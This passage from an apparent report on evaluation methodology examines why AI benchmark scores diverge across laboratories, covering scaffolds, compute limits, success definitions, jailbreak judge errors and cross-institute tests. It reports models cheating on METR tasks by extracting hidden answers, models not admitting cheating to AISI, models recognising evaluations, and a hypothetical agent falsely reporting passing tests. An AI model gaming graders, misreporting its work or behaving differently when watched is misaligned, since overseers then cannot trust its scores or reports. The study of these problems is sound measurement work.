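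HAL has a real example with two models and two scaffolds. CORE-Bench Hard consists of 45 tasks in which an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code and data. HAL's own pages for the scaffolds *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* list these scores, in per cent:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1 | 42.2 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2 | 77.8 | 60.0 |
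| Average | 46.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 |

Each model's average lies 6.67 points from the overall average, so the model part is 6.67², or 44.4. The scaffolds' averages happen to be the same two numbers, so the scaffold part is also 44.4. If these were the only effects, Opus 4.5 with Claude Code would score 60.0 + 60.0 − 53.3 = 66.7. It scored 11.1 points more, and the other three cells also differ from their predicted values by 11.1 points. The interaction part is therefore 11.1², or 123.5, which is 58% of the total of 212.3.

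Opus 4.5 scores 36 points higher than Opus 4.1 with Claude Code but 9 points lower with CORE-Agent. The average, 13 points higher, describes neither result. The 9-point deficit is only four tasks, and Opus 4.1 with high reasoning scored the same 42.2% under CORE-Agent as Opus 4.5, so the reversal may be due to chance. The 16 extra tasks that Opus 4.5 solved with Claude Code are hard to attribute to chance. A table with one score per cell cannot separate chance from an interaction between model and agent software, which is why *MedicalHarness* (2026) reports the variation between repeated runs as a fourth part.

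Other grids give very different results. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of the benchmark, ran three models with three scaffolds on all 642 tasks:

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Applying the formula to all three grids gives these shares of the variance:

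| Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| HAL's four scores | 21% | 21% | 58% |
| Dan and colleagues | 80% | 9% | 11% |

Dan and colleagues report much smaller percentages, 2.7% for the model and 0.3% for the scaffold, because they divide up the variation in individual successes and failures, most of which comes from the task and from chance. The ratio is the same, about nine to one in favour of the model.

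The choice of models and scaffolds explains much of the contrast. Zhang and colleagues picked three models within a point of each other on a coding leaderboard and compared them on scaffolds that ranged from deliberately bare to elaborate. Dan and colleagues used three working products. One of their models was clearly weaker than the other two, which had almost no room to improve. A variance share therefore applies only to the set of models and scaffolds it was measured on.

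Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable ability, and they don't present their ratio as universal. Even their own tasks are not especially long, since 91 of the 100 are repairs that should take a person under an hour. When models differ widely in ability, the choice of model matters more than the scaffold. Shi and colleagues ran eight models, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks, testing each model with both a common scaffold and its developer's own. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, they estimated that the range between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. The scaffold range was still 0.087 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

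A well-known scaffold doesn't raise every score by the same amount either. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), Opus 4.5 did no better with Claude Code than with ReAct, a simple loop. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of resampled comparisons. The same model and scaffold did so well on CORE-Bench probably in part because CORE-Agent, the scaffold used for comparison there, suited Opus 4.5 badly.

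Some evidence suggests that stronger models depend less on their scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published SWE-bench results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds, while Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covered ten models and seven scaffolds, the correlation between a model's average score and how much its results varied between scaffolds was −0.73 when a score of 0.8 counted as success. It was +0.16 when only full marks counted, so the trend may depend on the pass mark.

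### Memory and processors

Two laboratories with the same model and scaffold can still run different tests if their computers have different limits. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Suppose it recommends 2 GB of memory for the school-report repair. Container software has two memory settings, the amount it reserves in advance and the limit at which it kills the container. Both laboratories follow the recommendation by reserving 2 GB, but one also sets the limit to 2 GB and the other sets it to 6 GB. If the agent briefly needs 2.1 GB while it installs a package, the first laboratory records a failure and the second laboratory's run continues.

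Anthropic's engineers came across this when their Terminal-Bench scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As they explain in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from early 2026, their system killed any container that exceeded the recommendation, while the leaderboard's hosting service allowed temporary excesses. They then ran the benchmark under six levels of enforcement with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Three of the levels show the pattern:

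| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the recommendation | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | no significant change |
| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points |

Raising the limit to as much as three times the recommendation mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Raising it further let agents solve problems in ways that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running tests that need a lot of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. A laboratory that changes the limit can therefore favour one model's approach over another's.

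Computing limits change scores less on tasks that need fewer resources. On 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the configurations match.

In SQL's terms this was an omission, because Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't state that enforcement was up to each laboratory, so laboratories had no reason to record how they handled it. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both settings, far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two settings differ only by chance.

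Terminal-Bench (2026) repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, including eight whose resources were too small for at least one valid approach. Opus 4.6 with Claude Code scored 12.1% higher on the revised test, though the repairs also fixed outdated downloads and faulty instructions. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team calibrated resources by Anthropic's method and required a new run after any change to them.

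### Time and tokens

A time limit leaves a similar gap, because someone has to decide how to grade a run that reaches it. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code the agent had produced by then. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 tasks but passed 65 of them, and its overall score was 94.9%. A laboratory that counted every timeout as a failure would have reported about 84.8% for the same runs.

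How long a task takes also depends on the speed of the service that runs the model. Anthropic's engineers noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of traffic, but they haven't measured the effect formally. A generous time limit mostly removes the problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely take that long.

Scaffolds can also have their own time limits. Mini-swe-agent kills any single command after 30 seconds by default, so a test run that takes a minute won't finish.

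The effect of a token budget depends on the scaffold, because some scaffolds use far more tokens than others. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, at nearly the same score. A budget of 2 million tokens could therefore lower its score with mini-swe-agent but hardly affect it with Pi. METR worried about this when it tested Claude Code, so it raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million tokens to 32 million. The preliminary result barely changed, which suggests that 8 million had been enough.

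A limit on the length of each reply can affect a score even when the total token limit is generous. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs, Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes hit its output limit. The team had not switched on a setting that allows longer replies and thinks it might have helped.

### One locked scaffold or several

Many evaluators respond by running every model with the same scaffold. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* used mini-swe-agent for all models, and its top three in September 2026 scored 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold usually good enough for comparing models, and warns that customising one for each model risks tuning it to the test. Using one scaffold also takes little effort, and it makes differences in scores much easier to interpret because no model has had better engineers working on its tools.

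One objection to locking the scaffold is that the score then measures how well each model fits that scaffold. HAL had planned its leaderboard around common scaffolds because it assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely coupled. The HAL team's post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* concedes that this assumption may no longer hold. Before any correction of grading errors, Opus 4.5 scored 42% with HAL's standard scaffold, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code. The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned the model to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, may have hindered it. The locked score would have misled someone who wanted to know whether AI could reproduce scientific papers.

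Letting each developer use its own scaffold avoids that mistake, but the scores then compare combinations of model and scaffold. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 3.0 lists GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex at 34.4% and Fable 5 with Claude Code at 33.8%. These scores help a customer choose between the two products, but they don't show which model is better. The leaderboard also lists GLM 5.2 at 5.1% in Claude Code, a competitor's scaffold. Nobody can tell from that score how much of the weakness lies in the model.

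Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put figures on the difference between these questions. They define reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things ranked. For 22 agent benchmarks, the reliability of ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold was 0.94 to 0.99. For ranking the models themselves it was between 0.15 and 0.84. More tasks would not help much, because with unlimited tasks the reliability of a model ranking can rise only to

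M / (M + I / *s*)

where M is the variance between models, I is the variance of the interaction and *s* is the number of scaffolds. If M and I are equal, one scaffold gives at most 0.5, however long the test. Four scaffolds give 0.8. Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would add at most about 0.10 on the benchmarks they studied. Their HAL data include only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, so the individual estimates are rough.

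Zhang and colleagues accept that a locked scaffold is valid for ranking models under that scaffold. As an alternative, they propose a factorial design, which runs every model with every scaffold and reports the variance components and any reversals in ranking. The design needs at least two models and two scaffolds, with the tasks, computers and stopping rules held constant. Readers can then see whether one model still leads another when the scaffold changes, which scores from a single scaffold can't show.

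The main drawback of testing each model with several scaffolds is cost, which grows with the number of models times the number of scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues' small grid cost $216, but Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 with only two scaffolds per model. By Vals AI's figures, Claude Opus 5 costs $1.29 per problem on SWE-bench Verified, or $645 for all 500. At that price, testing ten models once with one scaffold would cost $6,450, and testing them twice with each of four scaffolds would cost $51,600.

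The result of a factorial design also depends on which scaffolds the evaluator chooses. The evaluator will find that scaffolds matter a great deal if the set includes a very bare one, but may find that they hardly matter if it consists of three polished products. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed way to measure how different two scaffolds are. Without one, two laboratories could both run careful factorial studies of the same models and disagree about how much of the score is due to the model.

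## How definitions of success and behaviour change a score

Two laboratories can get identical outputs from a model and still report different rates because they count different things. This happens often on tests of finished work, honesty or harm.

Suppose an agent tries to repair the school-report program 200 times and writes to the teacher after each attempt. In 30 of the messages, it claims that every test passed when at least one failed. One laboratory defines deception as a false statement about the agent's own work and reports a rate of 15%. Another also requires a sign in the agent's reasoning that it knew about the failure, finds one in 12 of the 30 cases, and reports 6%. Both rates are correct under the definitions used, and official guidance mostly leaves out tests of this kind, so neither laboratory can cite it to settle which definition to use.

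### From a construct to a reported rate

Social scientists have spent decades measuring things like democracy and media bias, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. AI evaluators are in much the same position, argue Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They adapt a framework with four levels, which for the deception test would look like this:

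1. The background concept is everything people might mean by deception, including lies, misleading omissions and perhaps bluffing in a game.
2. The systematised concept is an explicit definition, tied to something an observer can see, such as a claim about test results that the log contradicts.
3. The measurement instruments apply the definition. Here they might be a rubric, a judge model with its prompt, and a rule for combining the marks.
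4. The measurement is the reported rate, 15% or 6%.

The two laboratories differed at the second level. An evaluator can also skip that level. If the judge model's prompt is just "Did the agent deceive the user?", the score depends on a definition implicit in the model, which nobody has written down and which may change with the model's next version. Wallach and colleagues add that outsiders then have little chance to object. A teacher who relies on the agent's messages may have strong views about what counts as deceiving her, but she is unlikely to discover which definition was used if it exists only inside a judge model.

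They also separate conceptual debates over whether the definition is right from operational debates over whether the instruments apply it properly. Their running example is a test for text that demeans social groups. The researchers choose the groups, list linguistic patterns such as equating a group with an animal, and count how often each pattern appears. If a colleague objects that the list leaves out common slurs, the dispute is about the definition, and more checking can't settle it. Checking can settle a dispute about the instrument, such as a complaint that tired annotators missed half of the animal comparisons.

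A precise definition isn't necessarily a good one. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) imagine a test that counts a reply as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Any two laboratories would classify every reply the same way, so the rate of undesirable replies would be repeatable, but it would not measure safety.

The hibiscus test lacks construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the construct. One way to check for construct validity is to compare tests with each other, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains for mathematics. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together (convergent validity), in a pattern that distinguishes them from tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). The deception test might do badly on the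 second check. An agent that always repairs the program never has a failure to hide, so a low deception rate may partly reflect coding skill. Dividing by the number of runs with a failed test would help, but it would change the definition again.

Benchmark designers often leave these definitions unsettled. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers classed 47.8% of the definitions as contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a written, widely agreed definition. Definitions were a particular problem for alignment benchmarks, which had targets such as "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and that evidence could be as slight as a remark that the design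 captured users' intentions better.

Agreement between the reviewers was moderate. On 46 papers that two people coded, it averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The percentages are therefore approximate, and some readers would presumably disagree with the reviewers about which definitions are contested. The review also predates most of the agent benchmarks that laboratories now rely on.

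### When a coding task counts as done

Success seems easy to define in coding, because a program can check the work. According to Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified grades a patch (a proposed change to the code) with two sets of tests. The Fail-to-Pass tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The Pass-to-Pass tests passed before the change and should still pass. In effect, the benchmark defines success as passing both sets.

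Tests can be too lenient for that purpose. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) deals with agent benchmarks whose graders accept wrong or empty work. If the only test for the school-report repair is that the program no longer crashes, a patch that silently drops Cara from the report will pass. Or suppose a customer asks an airline's agent for a refund that the rules forbid, and the grader checks only that the booking database hasn't changed. An agent that gave up at the first step would get full marks.

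Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that many come from pull requests (developers' proposals to change a project's code) and that developers wrote them to check one particular change. A test that looks for the words "no mark" would reject a good patch that prints "absent".

So far, success has meant that a patch fixes the reported problem, and the only dispute has been whether the tests detect this. A stricter definition is that the project's maintainers would accept the patch. METR (2026) compared the two definitions in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models. They were not told whether a patch came from a person or a model. Almost all the AI patches had already passed the tests.

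The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Some of their rejections of AI patches must therefore reflect ordinary disagreement between maintainers. METR adjusts for this by dividing a model's acceptance rate by the human rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 34 / 68, or 50%.

After the adjustment, the maintainers' rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated tests' rate, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap is 35 points. Both calculations use the same reviews, so the 11-point difference comes entirely from how 100% is defined.

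Maintainers rejected some patches because the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else. These patches are failures by almost any definition, but they passed the tests. Maintainers rejected others over code quality, which the benchmark wasn't designed to measure, for instance because the code ignored the project's conventions. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study, so scoring by maintainer review instead of tests would probably lower GPT-5's score more and could change a ranking.

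METR rarely found the opposite error. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 reported problems, and the tests had rejected valid work for only one of those problems.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and try again. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of satisfying a maintainer. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Models have since scored above 95% on SWE-bench Verified, and the gap for them could be larger or smaller. The study gives only weak evidence about the trend. The maintainers' rate seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than the test rate, but most of that difference disappears when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

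### Runs that exploit the grader

Agents sometimes pass a test by getting round it. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, shows how much can then depend on one scoring rule. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and runs the model on each task six times. It then fits a curve to the successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, a curve of this kind has the form:

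log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power *a*/*b*. Because the ratio is an exponent, a modest change in the marks can have a huge effect. Here are two invented curves:

| *a* | *b* | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 97% | 38% | 11.3 hours |
| 4 | 0.5 | 98% | 88% | 256 hours |

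The two curves are practically the same on short tasks. If a reviewer changed enough of the marks on the longest tasks from failure to success, the first curve would resemble the second.

Something close to this happened in June 2026. METR (2026), in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, reported that OpenAI's model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its simple ReAct scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR gave three estimates from the same runs:

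| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. By comparison, when METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March 2026, its estimated horizons for recent models fell by up to 20%. METR does not consider any of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust, and it had already warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

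If the score is meant to measure the ability to do the work, counting these cheating runs as successes is wrong, because the model didn't do the work. Counting them as failures is more defensible but probably a little harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without it. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval runs to 11,400 hours. For measuring ability, METR's usual rule of counting them as failures seems the best of the three, as long as readers treat the result as roughly a lower estimate. Someone studying the model's honesty would want the number of cheating runs instead.

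That number also depends on the definition of cheating. METR counts behaviour in which the model "improves evaluation performance by exploiting bugs" or by using strategies that the task forbids. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), as quoted by Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026), counts any action that is outside the task's scope or "explicitly disallowed by the rules", if the model takes it to reach a goal by an unintended route. If an agent searches another machine on the network for the answer, finds nothing and then solves the task properly, AISI's definition seems to cover the search. METR's may not, because the search didn't improve the agent's performance, though in practice METR does refer to cheating "attempts".

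Scores also depend on how thoroughly a laboratory looks for cheating. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before anyone changes a mark. A laboratory that checked less thoroughly would find less cheating and, under the usual rule, report a longer time horizon. Asking models whether they cheated is a poor substitute for these checks, because AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. METR also thinks that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats, so laboratories may differ in how much cheating occurs as well as in how much they detect.

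Even when nobody disputes how the tasks were marked, the time horizon has a problem of construct validity. It expresses ability in hours, which suggests that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they take people longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

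### Refusal, compliance and harm

Safety tests often measure how frequently testers can get a model to produce something harmful. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (a person, a simple program or a judge model) marks as successful. "Successful" can mean that the model did what the request asked, or that the output could actually hurt someone, and the two definitions often give different results. For example, a model asked for a fake news story may comply but write one so absurd that nobody could believe it, so it does no obvious harm.

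The choice is somewhat like the one between the broad and strict readings of a dirty read in SQL-92, except that SQL-92 did provide a written definition to interpret. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on this kind of testing and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Most of the others took one from earlier work or left the definition to whichever judge they used.

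To see what difference this makes, Wan and colleagues fixed the outputs and changed only the judge. They applied eight automated judges to 1,040 replies from two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and one of the researchers labelled every reply by hand under a written guideline. That person counted 48 replies, or 4.6%, as successes. Their counts of missed successes and extra flags for four of the judges give these overall rates:

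| Judge | How it decides | Missed, out of 48 | Extra flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | no refusal phrase in the reply | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | unsafe text | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | clear instance of the requested behaviour | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | harm categories, applied to the reply alone | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's overall rate is the closest of the four to the human rate, even though it flagged only 13 of the 48 successes, because its misses and extra flags nearly cancel out. Two laboratories could therefore report similar rates while counting almost entirely different replies as successes.

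Two of the judges also gave opposite results on which model was more vulnerable. The human labels show little difference, with 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look safer, with 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation made it look more vulnerable, with 3.5% and 7.7%. Of these two gaps, only the OpenAI Moderation one is statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The other six judges put the models within a percentage point of each other.

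Different definitions of harm explain only part of this variation. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were replies to requests for misinformation, so those misses reflect a different definition. But it also flagged refusals to help with weapons because they mentioned bombs, which is an error under any reasonable definition of harm. A third cause is the cutoff. One judge model marked replies from 1 to 5, and counting marks of 3 and above gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

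The human labels come from one annotator, and Wan and colleagues offer them as a reference point rather than the truth. Their guideline mixes the two ideas of success. A reply about weapons or hacking counts if it provides steps, even ones that wouldn't work, but for fake news the harm has to be plausible. That seems sensible, though another team could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. The labels also depend on the annotator's knowledge, since someone who knows little about a country may not notice a false claim about its history.

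Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two attack success rates makes sense only under two conditions. The rates must be estimates of comparable quantities, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The first condition can fail through something as dull as the number of attempts. If a model gives a harmful reply to some request with probability *p* each time, and a laboratory counts the request as a success when at least one of *k* replies is harmful, the chance of a success is:

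1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If each reply has a probability *p* = 1% of success, a laboratory that asks once will nearly always record a failure, but one that asks 392 times will record a success with probability 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two methods, which reported success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The 0.89 was based on the best of 392 replies to each request and the 0.31 on a single reply, so the rates don't show which method is more effective.

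The list of requests can also be flawed. One well-known study included 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was fine in two. A model that answers the last two is behaving properly, but the test counts both answers as successful attacks, so a model that refuses everything gets the best safety score.

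Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. METR, for example, noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. A model that gives identical outputs in two laboratories may therefore behave differently in use.

### What judge errors do to a rate

When laboratories do agree on a definition, they still have to allow for the judge's mistakes. Two numbers describe these. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves alone. The replies it flags are the harmful ones it catches plus the harmless ones it gets wrong, so on average:

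observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Take 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 95 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 10.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 17.0% |

The second judge misses a fifth of the harmful replies but still overestimates how many replies are harmful, because it also marks some harmless replies as harmful and there are far more harmless replies. The overestimate grows relative to the true rate as models get safer. If a new version of the model cut the true rate tenfold, from 10% to 1%, the second judge's figure would fall by only about a third, from 17.0% to 10.7%.

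Using the same judge for every model doesn't make a comparison fair, since a judge may find some models harder to read than others. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each, yet it reports 46% for one and 60% for the other. Those figures imply the following:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rate |
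|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 46% |
| System B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 60% |

Overall accuracy hides the difference because A's higher specificity offsets its lower sensitivity. In a reported real case, two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made that mistake with other models.

A laboratory that knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true rate:

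true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the second judge in the first table this gives (0.17 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 10%, and for the first it gives (0.104 − 0.01) / 0.94, also 10%. Two laboratories with very different judges can therefore arrive at the same answer. (The formula breaks down if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags harmful and harmless replies equally often and its marks contain no information.)

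The laboratory has to estimate both numbers from replies that people have labelled, and a small sample leaves too much uncertainty. Suppose it checks the second judge on 100 harmless replies and finds 10 false flags. The 95% interval for the false-flag rate is roughly 4% to 16%. With sensitivity fixed at 0.80, the corrected rate would be 17% if the false-flag rate were 4%, and under 2% if it were 16%.

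The labelled replies must also come from the model under test. The counts from Wan and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 Llama-2 replies that the annotator had labelled as successes, but only 10 of the 26 from Llama-3. Most of the ones it missed from Llama-3 were replies to requests for misinformation. Pooling the two models gives a sensitivity of 0.56, and a correction with that figure makes the comparison worse:

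| Model | Classifier's rate | After pooled correction | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.4% | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3 | 1.9% | 2.4% | 5.0% |

Llama-2 now appears almost three times as vulnerable as Llama-3, although the human annotator found it slightly less vulnerable. Correcting each model's score separately would have reproduced the annotator's figures.

### When the definitions differ

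This kind of correction can't reconcile laboratories that define harm differently. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a judge matches a set of labels, and those labels depend on a definition of harm. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, 100 comply with a harmful request, and 30 of those 100 contain something a person could use to do harm. One laboratory counts all 100 replies, while another counts only the 30. If both have perfect judges, they report 10% and 3%, and the formula changes neither figure. If their judges are imperfect, the formula brings their scores back to 10% and 3%.

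One might try to convert one rate into the other by treating the first laboratory's judge as a bad judge of usable harm. It flags all 30 usable replies, so its sensitivity is 1. It also flags 70 of the other 970, so its specificity is 0.928. Putting these values into the formula correctly converts 10% to 3%.

But the conversion works only for this model. Another model might also comply 100 times in 1,000 but give usable replies in 90 of those cases because it knows more chemistry. The first laboratory would again report 10%, and the conversion would again give 3%, when the right figure is 9%. The 70 "false flags" were replies in which the first model complied without being much use, not mistakes by the judge, and how often such replies occur depends on the model. To find the second laboratory's rate for the new model, someone would have to mark its replies again under the second definition.

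## What happened when different organisations ran the same evaluation

Most of the evidence so far comes from single teams that changed one part of a test and measured how the score changed. Separate organisations rarely test the same model on the same benchmark and publish both results. In the collection that Reuel and colleagues analysed, 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one party.

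### Scores from more than one source

Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. In 94 of them, or 51.9%, the scores were more than 5% apart. The share is 7.2% among all model-benchmark pairs with scores from more than one organisation, presumably because many of those organisations used different metrics, so their scores could not be compared.

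Some of the 94 gaps may be due to chance, because the check uses the same threshold for every test and ignores sampling noise. Suppose a model's true score is 80% and two laboratories each test it on their own random sample of questions:

| Questions in each sample | Chance of a gap above 5 points |
|---|---|
| 50 | 53% |
| 200 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

Laboratories that use the same questions would see smaller gaps, but on a short agent benchmark, chance alone could still produce a gap above the threshold fairly often. The 181 cases are also not a random sample, since more sources report results for popular models and tests.

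An older comparison is easier to interpret because one team produced half of the scores. In 2024 Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, tested 25 models on all 57 MMLU subjects and compared the results with the developers' own figures. The benchmark was the same, but the prompts and software often differed. Sorting their results by whether the public could download the model gives a clear pattern:

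| Models | Number | Average difference (HELM minus developer) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available only through a company's servers | 8 | −3.1 points | −5.0 to −1.4 |
| Downloadable | 17 | +0.5 points | −3.5 to +1.8 |

With about 14,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 80% is a third of a point, so the gap in the first row is too large to be due to chance. Unequal access may be part of the explanation. Anthropic's interface rejected prompts for Claude 2 that weren't in its own dialogue format, and Claude 3 answered in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to give a single letter. Some developers had also tested private versions of their models. Developers may also have chosen prompts that suited their models, or published the best of several results. All eight gaps favour the developer, which is consistent with selective reporting, but also with a standard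 prompt that worked badly for chat models.

The gaps between the developers' figures and HELM's were large enough to change a ranking. Claude 2.1 scored higher than Mixtral 8x22B in the developers' figures (78.5% to 77.6%) but lower in HELM (73.5% to 77.8%).

Mai and Liang also describe a Google blog post that compared Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 using scores from different methods. Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with an elaborate method that included written reasoning, while GPT-4 scored 86.4%, the figure OpenAI published, with an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples. With an ordinary prompt Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, so which model appeared to be ahead depended on the method.

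### Three institutes and one model

The clearest direct evidence comes from late 2024, when the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) reports the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in writing. The model scored 96.4% in the US test, 94.8% in the UK test and 89.9% in the Singapore test.

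The teams then exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference to answer extraction and limits on reasoning length. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so more than 60% of the errors it first counted came from the set-up rather than the model's mathematics.

The remaining 1.6-point gap between the UK and the US is about two standard errors if one treats the runs as independent. Both used the same questions, so chance is a less likely explanation. The UK also seems to have used different worked examples from the other two.

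Before the correction, a buyer comparing the model with a rival that scored 93% would have chosen differently in Singapore and Washington.

The institutes deliberately varied their prompts on SQuAD2.0, a test made up of questions about passages. Some questions can't be answered from the passage, so a model can fail by inventing an answer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how much of the model's answer is in the answer key) and recall (how much of the answer key is in the model's answer).

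| Institute | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
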